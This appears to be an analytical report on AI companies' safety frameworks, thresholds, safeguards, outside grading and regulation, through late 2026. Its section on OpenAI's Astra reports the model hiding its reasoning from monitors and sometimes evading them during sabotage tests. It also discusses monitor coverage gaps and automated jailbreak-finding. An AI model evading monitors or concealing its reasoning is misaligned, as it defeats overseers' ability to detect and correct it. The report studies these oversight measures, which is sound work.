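Suppose the extortion developer must show that no more than 20 percent of gangs can get past its safeguards. It hires independent teams to act as gangs. If 14 teams try and all of them fail, the developer can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 20 percent. If one team succeeds, the developer needs 22 teams in total. More capable models require more teams. A model that raised gangs' success rate to 8 percent would need 32 teams with no successes, and one that raised it to 20 percent would need 86. These calculations assume that the hired teams are as skilled and patient as real gangs.

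OpenAI sets no such number. Staff compile a Safeguards Report covering the routes to harm, the evidence for each safeguard, the residual risk and any limitations. An internal Safety Advisory Group then decides whether it is "confident" that the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members, makes the final decision and can act without the group, though the board can reverse its decision. The framework allows for outside testing but does not require it for every release. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises the framework's treatment of assurance and concludes that it "isn’t much of a commitment".

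Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety, ideally to outside bodies with the power to reject it. Its August 2026 Risk Report makes the case on misalignment in eight numbered claims, many with a likelihood expressed in words, and includes a section on limitations. Readers can see which claim they doubt, but the verbal likelihoods make the claims hard to combine. Anthropic considers severe and pervasive hidden misalignment "very unlikely", and thinks its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists. If those phrases mean 2 percent and 60 percent, the chance that the model is misaligned in this way and the safeguards fail is 0.8 percent. If they mean 5 percent and 55 percent, the chance is almost three times as high.

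Outside checks matter most where the company has a reason to accept weak evidence. Campos and colleagues propose that independent parties vet the methods for testing capability, and that a security level not count as valid until outsiders have audited it. They also noted in early 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated a process that could give strong assurance that a highly capable language model is safe. An assurance target for misalignment may therefore be impossible to meet for now, in which case the company should limit what the model can do or access.

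### Beating the bug bounty

Anthropic set one measurable target for the evidence that its safeguards work. It runs a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, but it worried that future attackers might be more capable than the participants. In February 2026, the company set a deadline of 1 January 2027 to become at least as good at finding jailbreaks internally as all of its hundreds of bounty participants combined. The goal applied to filters for chemical and biological weapons.

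Anthropic announced in October that it had succeeded. It compared an automated red-teaming system with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons filters between April and September, using the same eight questions and three generations of filters. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and filter, and matched it in the other. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks or months.

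This is a strong result for a goal with a clear comparison and a date, although Anthropic judged its own success. But it measures the quality of the testing, not the strength of the filters. A red-teaming system that finds more jailbreaks provides better evidence about the filters, and that evidence may show that they are weak. The result also raises the question of what an attacker with a similar system could do in two days. To show how much risk remains, Anthropic would need to publish how much effort each jailbreak took, how much dangerous help it gave and how quickly the company fixed it.

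Anthropic sees the achievement as a step towards staying ahead of state-sponsored attackers. Outperforming bounty hunters doesn't show that Anthropic can do this yet, because a state could employ a full-time team and keep its jailbreaks secret.

### What OpenAI put in place for Astra

When OpenAI suspected in August 2026 that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, its framework contained no safeguards for that level. For all three categories, the framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The company had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it had not done so by September 2026.

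The company therefore had to write the requirements while it was building the model. It set out two, one for each route to harm:

| Route to harm | Objective | Main safeguards | Evidence published on 1 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious users | Robustly prevent them from attacking hardened systems with Astra | Refusal training, filters, stricter limits for risky accounts, restricted access to advanced cyber features | 91.5% refusals on jailbreak tests |
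| Misaligned actions by Astra | Rapidly detect and contain actions that could do significant real-world harm | Alignment training, isolation, monitoring and automatic stops | No attempts to attack surrounding systems in a test where GPT-5.6 Sol made them 56% of the time |

These objectives are rightly stated as outcomes, but "robustly" and "rapidly" are vague. The announcement has no separate objective for preventing theft of the weights, though the framework calls for Critical security controls as well as safeguards. OpenAI mentions in its launch overview that it encrypted saved copies of the model.

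The most measurable target is OpenAI's for monitoring during development, which aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitors detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The combined hour is short compared with the 29 hours Astra needed to build its first browser attack, but long enough to copy a password or some files. OpenAI was willing to commit substantial computing power to this monitoring, roughly 20 percent of what the monitored work uses.

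A monitor's coverage matters as much as its performance. If a monitor caught 95 percent of dangerous actions in the work it covered, but covered only 60 percent of the work, it would catch 57 percent overall. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, but it had not applied its monitoring to all training and testing that used tools. It has since extended monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for each stage, from isolated environments during research to protection against misuse after release.

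OpenAI's monitors became weaker just as the company came to need them more. They rely partly on reading a model's written reasoning, and Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what that reasoning reveals. When testers told Astra to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, it sometimes evaded the monitors. OpenAI found Astra better behaved overall, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But flags count only the misbehaviour that is detected, so part of the fall could in principle come from Astra hiding it better.

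Whether OpenAI followed its own rule depends on how strictly one reads it. On 18 August, some work on Astra that met the new controls was continuing, while much of the rest remained paused. A strict reader could say that all development should have stopped. OpenAI could answer that it had not yet confirmed the Critical level and had specified controls for the work that continued. Either way, an if-then rule is meant partly to make a company prepare its safeguards before it needs them, but OpenAI completed its safeguards for Astra in the 25 days after the alarm.

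### Paths to disaster that nobody has listed

A developer can calculate an 80 percent target only for routes to harm that it has thought of. Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that this limitation makes the whole approach misleading when the worst outcome is human extinction. They write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of superhuman AI, but the views are their own.

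In their view, companies list the dangers they can foresee, guard against those and treat the rest as small enough to ignore, which is like crossing a minefield with a plan for avoiding only the mines one can detect. They also argue that partial coverage can fail completely against a capable opponent. A model that searches for weaknesses may still get through nearly every time, even if 99 percent of the possible routes are protected.

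They want each company to publish estimates of its total risk, the reliability of its safeguards, the chance that its tests miss a dangerous ability, and the residual risk it will accept. The main purpose of publishing these numbers is to open them to criticism. The frameworks they reviewed date from December 2023 to March 2025, and some of their complaints are now outdated, such as the one about a lack of attention to risks inside the company. But none of the major frameworks yet states a numerical limit on total residual risk.

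Simple arithmetic supports their concern. Suppose the extortion developer met its $100 million tolerance exactly, but its model also carried a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster that nobody had imagined. That would add $1 billion a year in expected harm, ten times the tolerance. Even a 1 in 10,000 chance would add $100 million, as much as the whole tolerance. The developer could not learn from experience that the chance was below even that level, because it would take about 30,000 years without a disaster to be 95 percent confident of it.

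One reply is that a number for unimagined dangers would be a guess, and publishing it could suggest even more confidence than leaving it out. Collman and colleagues answer that sound engineering requires an estimate even when it is a guess, and that poor understanding should be expressed as a wide range. They are right that a wide range would be more informative than no estimate. But a company that guessed 1 in a million and one that guessed 1 in 10 could both defend their figures, so the estimate could hardly settle whether to release a model.

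A better reply is that some safeguards work even against dangers no one foresaw. A network with no route to the internet limits what a model can do whatever its plan is, and a slow release gives people time to notice surprises. OpenAI designed its new research environments so that a single compromise should not give a model unauthorised access to the internet, which could stop attacks no one at the company had thought of. Safeguards like these can lower the risk from unlisted paths, but the developer still can't show how much risk remains. Collman and colleagues' objection therefore succeeds against any claim that a model's total risk is known to be acceptable, but is much weaker against a narrower claim, such as that a given set of safeguards removes 80 percent of the harm from extortion.

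## What outside graders and laws require, and how frameworks score

Developers set their own thresholds and mostly judge for themselves whether a model has crossed them. Since 2024, outside researchers have been working out how to grade developers' frameworks, and lawmakers in Europe and the United States have begun to set requirements for them. Both groups want developers to explain their thresholds, but the researchers ask for numbers much more often than the lawmakers do.

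### The 2024 rubric

Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, proposed seven criteria at a time when only four companies had published a framework. The criteria are credibility, robustness, feasibility, compliance, empowerment, transparency and external scrutiny. The rubric divides them into 21 indicators, and graders give each criterion a letter from A to F. Several indicators bear directly on thresholds:

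| Criterion | Indicator | What a grader would ask about a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility | Causal pathways | Does a logical chain connect the threshold to an acceptable level of risk? |
| Credibility | Empirical evidence | Do experiments or past cases support that chain? |
| Credibility | Expert opinion | Do relevant experts find it convincing? |
| Robustness | Safety margins | Will the company act before a model reaches the threshold, or protect it more than strictly necessary? |
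| Robustness | Stress testing | Has the company tried its framework against worst-case scenarios? |
| Transparency | Clarity | Is the wording precise enough to prevent misreading? |
| Transparency | Comprehensiveness | Does the framework state what counts as passing or failing a test? |
| Transparency | Rationales | Does the company explain why certain safeguards suit a given level of capability? |

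Alaga and colleagues advised against a single overall grade. Suppose a framework gets an F for credibility and robustness and an A for everything else. With four points for an A and none for an F, it averages 2.9, roughly a B, even though nobody has good reason to think it would keep risk acceptable. They suggested, as one alternative, multiplying the scores for effectiveness, adherence and assurance. This framework would then score zero, because effectiveness consists of credibility and robustness.

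### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks for SaferAI, the organisation behind the cybercrime models. They used 65 weighted criteria based on proposals by Campos and colleagues, which borrow from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0 percent on a criterion if it did not mention it and 100 percent if it met the highest possible standard. They published their reasons for all 780 scores and suggested improvements.

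| Company | Risk analysis, including thresholds | Risk identification | Safeguards and monitoring | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 21% | 26% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 28% | 32% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 18% | 17% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 27% | 23% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 21% | 22% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 13% | 7% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
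| Amazon | 16% | 11% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 21% | 22% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 11% | 14% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 14% | 12% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 5% | 7% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 17% | 16% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best practices combined | 39% | 47% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

A company that copied the best provision in any framework for each criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. It would score 75 percent on governance, where a company without a risk committee could copy G42's design, but only 39 percent on risk analysis. Copying would help least with thresholds, because no company has a well-justified numerical threshold.

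Anthropic ranks first because of its governance score. Without that category, OpenAI would lead by 33 percent to 29. On risk analysis alone, Meta also scores higher than Anthropic.

The detailed scores for risk analysis show where the reasoning from tolerable harm to safeguards breaks down:

| What SaferAI looked for | What it found |
|---|---|
| A risk tolerance that combines severity and probability | None; Meta, OpenAI and Magic got 10% for partial attempts |
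| A documented process for setting the tolerance | Nearly every company scored 0% |
| Capability thresholds described in words | Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta did best, at 50% |
| Capability thresholds in numbers | Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less |
| Security targets described in words | G42 scored 90%, Google and Meta 75% |
| Targets for safeguards against misuse, in words | OpenAI scored 75%, Anthropic 50% |
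| Targets for safeguards against misuse, in numbers | No company scored above 10% |
| Targets for evidence that a model will not escape control | OpenAI scored 50%; eight companies scored 0% |
| An argument that thresholds and safeguards together keep risk within the tolerance | Google scored 50%; half the companies scored 10% or less |
| A commitment to stop if safeguards fall short | Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI did best, at 50% |

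No framework contained a numerical target for safeguards against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1 percent. Google got 50 percent on numerical targets for security because its framework refers to RAND's security levels. That score is generous, since each level describes a class of attacker rather than a measurement.

Google also did best at connecting thresholds to safeguards. For example, it explained that someone who stole a model capable of advanced AI research could use it to build even more powerful models, which is a reason for stronger security. But no company could fully meet this criterion, because none had stated a full risk tolerance to compare the remaining risk with.

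Ten of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or less for monitoring changes in the outside world, such as attackers becoming more skilled or finding ways to draw out a model's full ability with fewer resources. A company that monitors only its models could miss a rise in risk that happens while the models stay the same.

A critic could object that SaferAI marks companies down for lacking numbers that nobody can yet estimate well, and Stelling and colleagues call their own benchmark aspirational. The objection has some merit for the criteria that require quantities, but it is much weaker for the criterion on how a company chose its tolerance, because a company could already explain that in words.

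Stelling and colleagues give a company credit for having a threshold, whether or not it is set at the right level. They also grade only the framework, so a company can score well without following it. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests, and in August it published a final framework without those thresholds.

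Two of the highest scores warrant caution. G42 came third, but SaferAI helped write its framework. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, and includes credit for a promise to pause training that the company has since weakened.

### A panel's grades in 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) grades companies on much more than their frameworks. The institute is a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Its panel of seven experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, judged nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The panel considered evidence available by 3 June, including research papers, test results and a survey that five of the companies answered.

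The domain for safety frameworks has four indicators: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. SaferAI uses the same four headings, and thresholds belong mainly under risk analysis and evaluation. But the panel gives one grade for the whole domain, and each reviewer decides how much weight to give each indicator. The individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much a company's thresholds affected its result.

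| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Recommendation or criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | Replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | Make thresholds measurable, "risk-tiered" and enforceable from outside; promise to notify authorities when a model crosses one |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | Make thresholds measurable and "risk-tiered"; clarify who can halt a release |
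| Meta | D+ | C− | Make thresholds measurable and "risk-tiered"; set up audits |
| Z.ai | D− | D− | No published framework |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | No published framework |
| xAI | F | D | No procedure connects crossing a threshold to a decision about release |
| DeepSeek | F | F | No published framework |
| Mistral | F | F | No published framework |

The criticism of xAI is the most serious, because a threshold doesn't constrain a developer if crossing it triggers no action. The panel also objected that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. Reviewers thought this had undermined frameworks across the industry.

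It is unclear why the panel asked OpenAI and Meta for "risk-tiered" thresholds, since both already have more than one level, and SaferAI gave them credit for this. The panel may want tiers based on the amount of risk rather than on capability, but the summary of its recommendations doesn't explain the term.

### Why graders disagree about Google and Meta

SaferAI scores Meta one point above Google DeepMind, while the Future of Life Institute scores Google well above Meta. AI Lab Watch gave Google 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to what each grader counts. SaferAI grades only the frameworks, and Meta's has more explicit commitments on threat modelling and on monitoring models after release. Google's relies more on phrases such as "if deemed necessary". The other graders also give credit for safety research and published test results, where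 Google does better.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the institute's panel also preferred Google in the domain that covers only frameworks. Timing may explain some of the rest, since both companies revised their frameworks in April 2026, after SaferAI's study. A one-point gap is also too small to mean much. Google would have tied if it had scored one step higher on SaferAI's scale, such as 50 percent instead of 25, on two or three criteria of average weight.

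SaferAI's scores are more useful for learning what a company has promised, and the institute's are more useful for a broader view of its conduct. Neither ranking shows which company's thresholds would stop a dangerous model in time.

### Risk tiers in the European Union's code

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms to the public. Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote the safety and security chapter of this code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Markus Anderljung, a co-author of the 2024 rubric, was one of the vice-chairs, and the chapter has several of the same requirements as the rubric.

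Another vice-chair reproduces the full text online in Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025). For each of four specified risks, a company that signs must:

- define tiers in terms of a model's capabilities, make them measurable, and include at least one that the model has not reached;
- describe the safeguards it would need at each tier;
- estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier that its models have reached so far;
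- justify how its use of the tiers keeps the risk acceptable;
- include a safety margin that allows for incomplete testing, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail.

The four risks are cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. For other risks, a company may use a different kind of criterion if tiers are unsuitable.

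A tier that a company's models haven't reached gives the company a reason to plan safeguards before it needs them. The second requirement is meant to prevent what happened at OpenAI, which had a Critical threshold for cybersecurity but no safeguards to go with it when Astra arrived. The forecasts serve the same purpose. According to the CADE Project's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, companies that signed the code have discussed combining their estimates into a forecast for the whole industry.

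Before a company puts a model on the market, it must send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies the remaining risk, describes the safety margins, and lists foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. If a company wrote that its argument depended on attackers needing expert help, for example, the office would know to look for evidence that they no longer need it. The company may not proceed until it can conclude that the risk is acceptable.

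As CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out, the code lets companies decide how much risk is acceptable but requires them to decide in advance, which makes it harder to relax the standard just before a release. Companies can still revise their frameworks, but they must record how and why in a changelog and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

The code is also less demanding about numbers than SaferAI. Companies must estimate the probability and severity of harm, but an estimate can be a word such as "moderate". The tiers must be measurable, but the main text doesn't explain what makes a tier measurable. A company could argue that "meaningful" uplift is measurable because it has tests for it, even if another company would set the threshold at a different level.

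### How OpenAI's tiers compare with the code

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is the public summary of the framework the company maintains under the code. It has three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It has no tiers for harmful manipulation, which includes election interference and other campaigns to distort public opinion.

OpenAI gives two reasons. It considers its approach to manipulation exploratory because the field is so new, and it thinks measures such as monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. The second reason is plausible, since an influence campaign depends on accounts, audiences and repeated messages that a laboratory test would not capture. But it mainly supports choosing different safeguards, and a tier would still be useful for deciding when a model needs stricter monitoring.

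The code also makes no exception for new fields. Manipulation is one of its four specified risks, so a company may not replace the tiers with another criterion. Google's manipulation threshold is exploratory and vague, but it shows that a company can at least write one. OpenAI's full framework, which only the regulator sees, may contain more than the summary.

A less obvious problem is that the public framework has no cyber tier above Astra's level, although the code requires at least one that the model has not reached. Tier 3, the highest, is essentially the Critical threshold, which Astra has already met. Without a fourth tier, OpenAI also has nothing to forecast and no stated point at which a model more capable than Astra would need stronger protection.

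The tiers for loss of control do include capabilities beyond those of current models. The highest tier describes a model that outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects and can hide from monitoring. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory too, except where they concern self-improvement.

OpenAI promises "appropriate" safety margins but doesn't state how large any of them is. As an example, it says it acts when it can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. This practice addresses the code's concern about incomplete testing, but not its concern about safeguards that fail.

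### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 requires less than the European code. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a large developer must write, implement, comply with and publish a framework. The framework must describe the thresholds the developer uses to identify capabilities that could cause a catastrophe, and how the developer assesses them. But the law sets no thresholds itself, makes multiple tiers optional and does not require a safety margin.

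Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, as Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) explains. They must also cover risks from using models inside the company, including the risk that models get around oversight. Developers must report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to a second California State Assembly analysis.

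New York's RAISE Act is similar. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said it would require large developers to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with California's and Illinois's laws, which also cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

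| | EU code and AI Act | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty on thresholds | Measurable tiers, a justification and a safety margin | A published description of the company's thresholds | A published safety protocol |
| Who chooses acceptable risk | The company, in advance | The company | The company |
| Who enforces it | The European Commission, through its AI Office | The state attorney general | The state attorney general, with a new oversight office |
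| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

A company with $20 billion in yearly revenue could be fined up to $600 million in Europe but at most $1 million for a violation in California. The European fine is for breaking the AI Act rather than the code itself, and following the code does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act.

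California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. The risk of a fine may discourage companies from setting precise thresholds. Suppose one company promises stronger safeguards once novices succeed in 11 percent of trials, and another promises them once a model gives "meaningful" help. If both release a model with which 15 percent of novices succeed and neither adds safeguards, the attorney general has a simple case against the first company and a difficult one against the second. The European requirement that tiers be measurable encourages precision, provided regulators insist on it.

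Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain California's approach in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment. AI changes so fast that detailed rules could soon be wrong, but waiting to regulate could leave people unprotected. The law therefore leaves companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies check their claims. That evidence can inform stricter rules later.

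A year after the law passed, much still depends on how California implements it, including how detailed it requires frameworks to be. Officials would have little to verify if the state accepted a bare statement that a company has thresholds. Requiring definitions, test results and reasons would let them compare companies. Singer and colleagues also think California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and better information on serious incidents.

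Lawmakers may have settled for this approach partly because more ambitious bills failed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the most demanding state proposals had made little progress, while modest ones that mirror what companies already do had become law. Moses (2026) points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that no California law sets a substantive standard that a model must meet before release.

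California could set baseline safety standards itself, rather than leaving them to the companies, under recommendations announced in November 2026 in the Governor's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment. The state could also order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI that designs its own successors. The announcement doesn't specify how much risk the standards would allow.

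California's audits are voluntary for now. Under SB 813, a recently signed law, the state will approve independent organisations to assess models. Moses reports that the criteria for approving these organisations are due by May 2027. A developer that passes an audit can cite it if someone later sues over harm from its AI.

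## Telling a justified threshold from one set too high

An auditor can check whether a developer has kept to its thresholds, but a developer that set them far too high would still pass. Finding out whether a threshold is too high requires examining the reasoning behind it. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is the most useful example, because the company changed the wording three times in 2026 and then declared in November that it had reached the threshold.

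### Whether the developer shows its reasoning

A developer that derives a threshold from a tolerable level of risk can publish the steps, and outsiders can look for weak ones. Anthropic's first policy set a threshold without such a derivation. It required stricter safeguards once a model could copy itself and keep itself running without human help. In October 2024 Anthropic downgraded this threshold to a checkpoint that leads only to further testing and preparation. It explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and that it no longer thought a model at that level needed the stricter safeguards.

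Anthropic had come to see that threshold as too low. A threshold chosen the same way could just as easily be too high, and nobody could tell from its wording.

The current threshold for automated research has a clearer purpose. Anthropic wants it to mark the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors, which then speed it up further. But the policy contains no calculation showing that this starts when the pace of progress doubles rather than when it increases by half. It also gives no reason why models that can replace the research staff should count even if they cost up to five times as much. Both figures may be sensible, but outsiders have nothing to check them against.

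### Whether the harm could happen earlier

Anthropic fears that very fast AI progress would bring other dangers, such as new weapons, before anyone could prepare for them. In the policy's example, effective computing power grows 9-fold in a normal year and 81-fold in a year when the pace of progress doubles, which meets the threshold. At one and a half times the normal pace, it would grow 27-fold, three times the normal gain, but would not meet the threshold. The policy doesn't explain why society could cope with 27-fold growth but not with 81-fold.

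The threshold is also much higher than the word "double" suggests. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much AI would have to speed up researchers to double the overall pace. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but was writing independently. Her argument has three steps:

- Progress comes from more computing power and from better algorithms. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast.
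- Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the amount of work has to rise by the square of the speed-up in algorithms, which means four to nine times.
- Researchers find the easy improvements first, so keeping up the faster pace takes more and more work. After several months the figure might be about ten.

Anthropic could therefore remain below its threshold even if a model made every researcher five times as fast, which most people would call a dramatic change. Cotra considers the figure of ten very uncertain, but it is close to the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff have informally reported.

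If the threshold were lower, such as researchers becoming twice as productive, Anthropic might have to apply its strictest safeguards years before AI progress became dangerous. A doubling of productivity would be the natural place for one of the earlier thresholds, with lighter requirements, that Anthropic has said may be sensible.

### Whether a small change reverses the verdict

Changing a single assumption moved the threshold for cyber-extortion from 1.33 percent to 1 percent. Something similar happened with a real threshold in August 2026, when Anthropic's public Risk Report put AI's effect on the company's research at "not yet" a factor of two.

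*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was that progress was just under twice as fast as before. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators.

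That is 1.5 percent below the threshold, and nobody can measure the pace of AI progress that precisely. A slightly different indicator or starting period could have put the result above the threshold. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

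If Anthropic had left a safety margin and decided to act at 1.8, an estimate of 1.97 would have been enough to trigger action, and the argument about the last 1.5 percent would not have mattered. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, similarly recommends that developers aim for good rather than perfect thresholds while data are scarce, and leave a margin for mistakes in estimating risk.

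### Whether safeguards could be ready in time

In the first week of November, Anthropic stated in its prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic amended the prospectus on 10 November to state that it had met the threshold. Outsiders therefore had about a week's notice.

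Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had published its assessment that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". It is good that the definition counts expected progress, because the company can then act before a dangerous model exists.

The lead time is still too short for some safeguards, such as isolated networks, which Anthropic doubted in May would be feasible within a year or two. If a safeguard takes two years to build, work on it has to start two years before the danger arrives, so a threshold that marks exactly where the danger begins can still be too high to trigger that work.

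A developer can solve this by setting a lower threshold that triggers preparation and a higher one by which the safeguards must be in place. OpenAI's two cyber levels could have worked this way if the company had specified safeguards for the upper level before Astra.

### Clauses about competitors

How high a threshold is set should depend on the harm a model could do, so it should not change because a rival has released a model. But OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic all let, or may let, other companies' models affect what they require of themselves.

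OpenAI introduced its clause in April 2025, with *Our updated Preparedness Framework*. The Decoder reported that OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk does not increase. OpenAI also promises to confirm first that the risks have changed, to announce the adjustment and to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The last promise would require little of OpenAI if the rival's safeguards were very weak.

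Since April 2026, Meta's "uniquely enable" condition has applied only to some models at its Critical level. If other companies' models count as alternatives, two equally dangerous models could each fail to meet the condition because the other exists. Meta could avoid this by stating that "uniquely" means compared with non-AI tools.

Anthropic has changed its approach twice. Its first policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. The second version allowed it to loosen them if any rival passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It promised to acknowledge the overall danger and to press the US government for regulation.

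Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, writing for GovAI, explain that before Version 3, from February 2026, Anthropic started from strong protections and could lower them if rivals did not match them. It now starts from weaker protections and promises stronger ones only if rivals adopt them or if it has a clear lead. The condition about rivals is met only if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has, or is about to have, a highly capable model can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained. This means a single careless competitor would release Anthropic from the promise.

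Conversely, if a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it. If an argument about marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the trust that helps oversee the company must approve the Risk Report. When industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic relies partly on such an argument, the report must compare the company with its rivals and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

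These clauses could let all companies lower their standards together. Suppose one company releases an unprotected model that raises the yearly chance of a biological attack by 1 percentage point. A second company with an equally capable model might add only 0.1 points by dropping its safeguards, because attackers already have the first model. A third might add even less. The second and third companies can both truthfully say they add little risk. If the first company then restores its safeguards, attackers will switch to another model and the risk will stay close to 1 point, so each company can cite the others' unprotected models to justify leaving its own unprotected.

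The same example supports the companies' reply. Once an unprotected model is available, a company that keeps its safeguards loses customers and barely hinders attackers. Anthropic argues that if it paused and others didn't, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and Anthropic would lose the ability to do safety research. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, has said that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop training models.

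The argument that a rival's model already poses the same risk is strongest for misuse of a model whose weights are public, because they cannot be recalled. If the rival offers its model only through its own service, it can still repair the safeguards, but the repair would be useless if a second unprotected model were available. The argument is weakest for misalignment, because each company running a model that might sabotage its developer's safety work adds its own risk in full, whereas an attacker needs only one model. Clauses about competitors should therefore not apply to dangers that come from inside a company.

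The reply also assumes that rivals would not follow a good example, which seems inconsistent with Anthropic's strategy. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which job candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice and tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. If Anthropic's example can raise its rivals' standards, it can also lower them.

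### Revisions made as models approach the threshold

A developer can also avoid crossing a threshold by moving it. xAI's final framework of August 2025 left out the draft's cyber thresholds, which Grok 4 had exceeded a month earlier. Those thresholds had been published only in a draft, and they may well have been poor. But an argument for dropping them would have been far more convincing before Grok 4's results than after.

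Anthropic's most disputed revision concerns AI R&D-4, a threshold that a model reached if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Once a model did, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks from a misaligned model and explaining how it had reduced them. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like.

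Two weeks later, version 3 replaced that threshold and the one above it with a single threshold, which a model reaches if it can compress two years of AI progress into one. This was essentially the old upper threshold. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic no longer promises to write the affirmative case, though its Risk Reports may contain some of the same analysis. Anthropic had also promised in 2025 to write a sabotage risk report for every later model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6, so it did not abandon the analysis when it removed the lower threshold.

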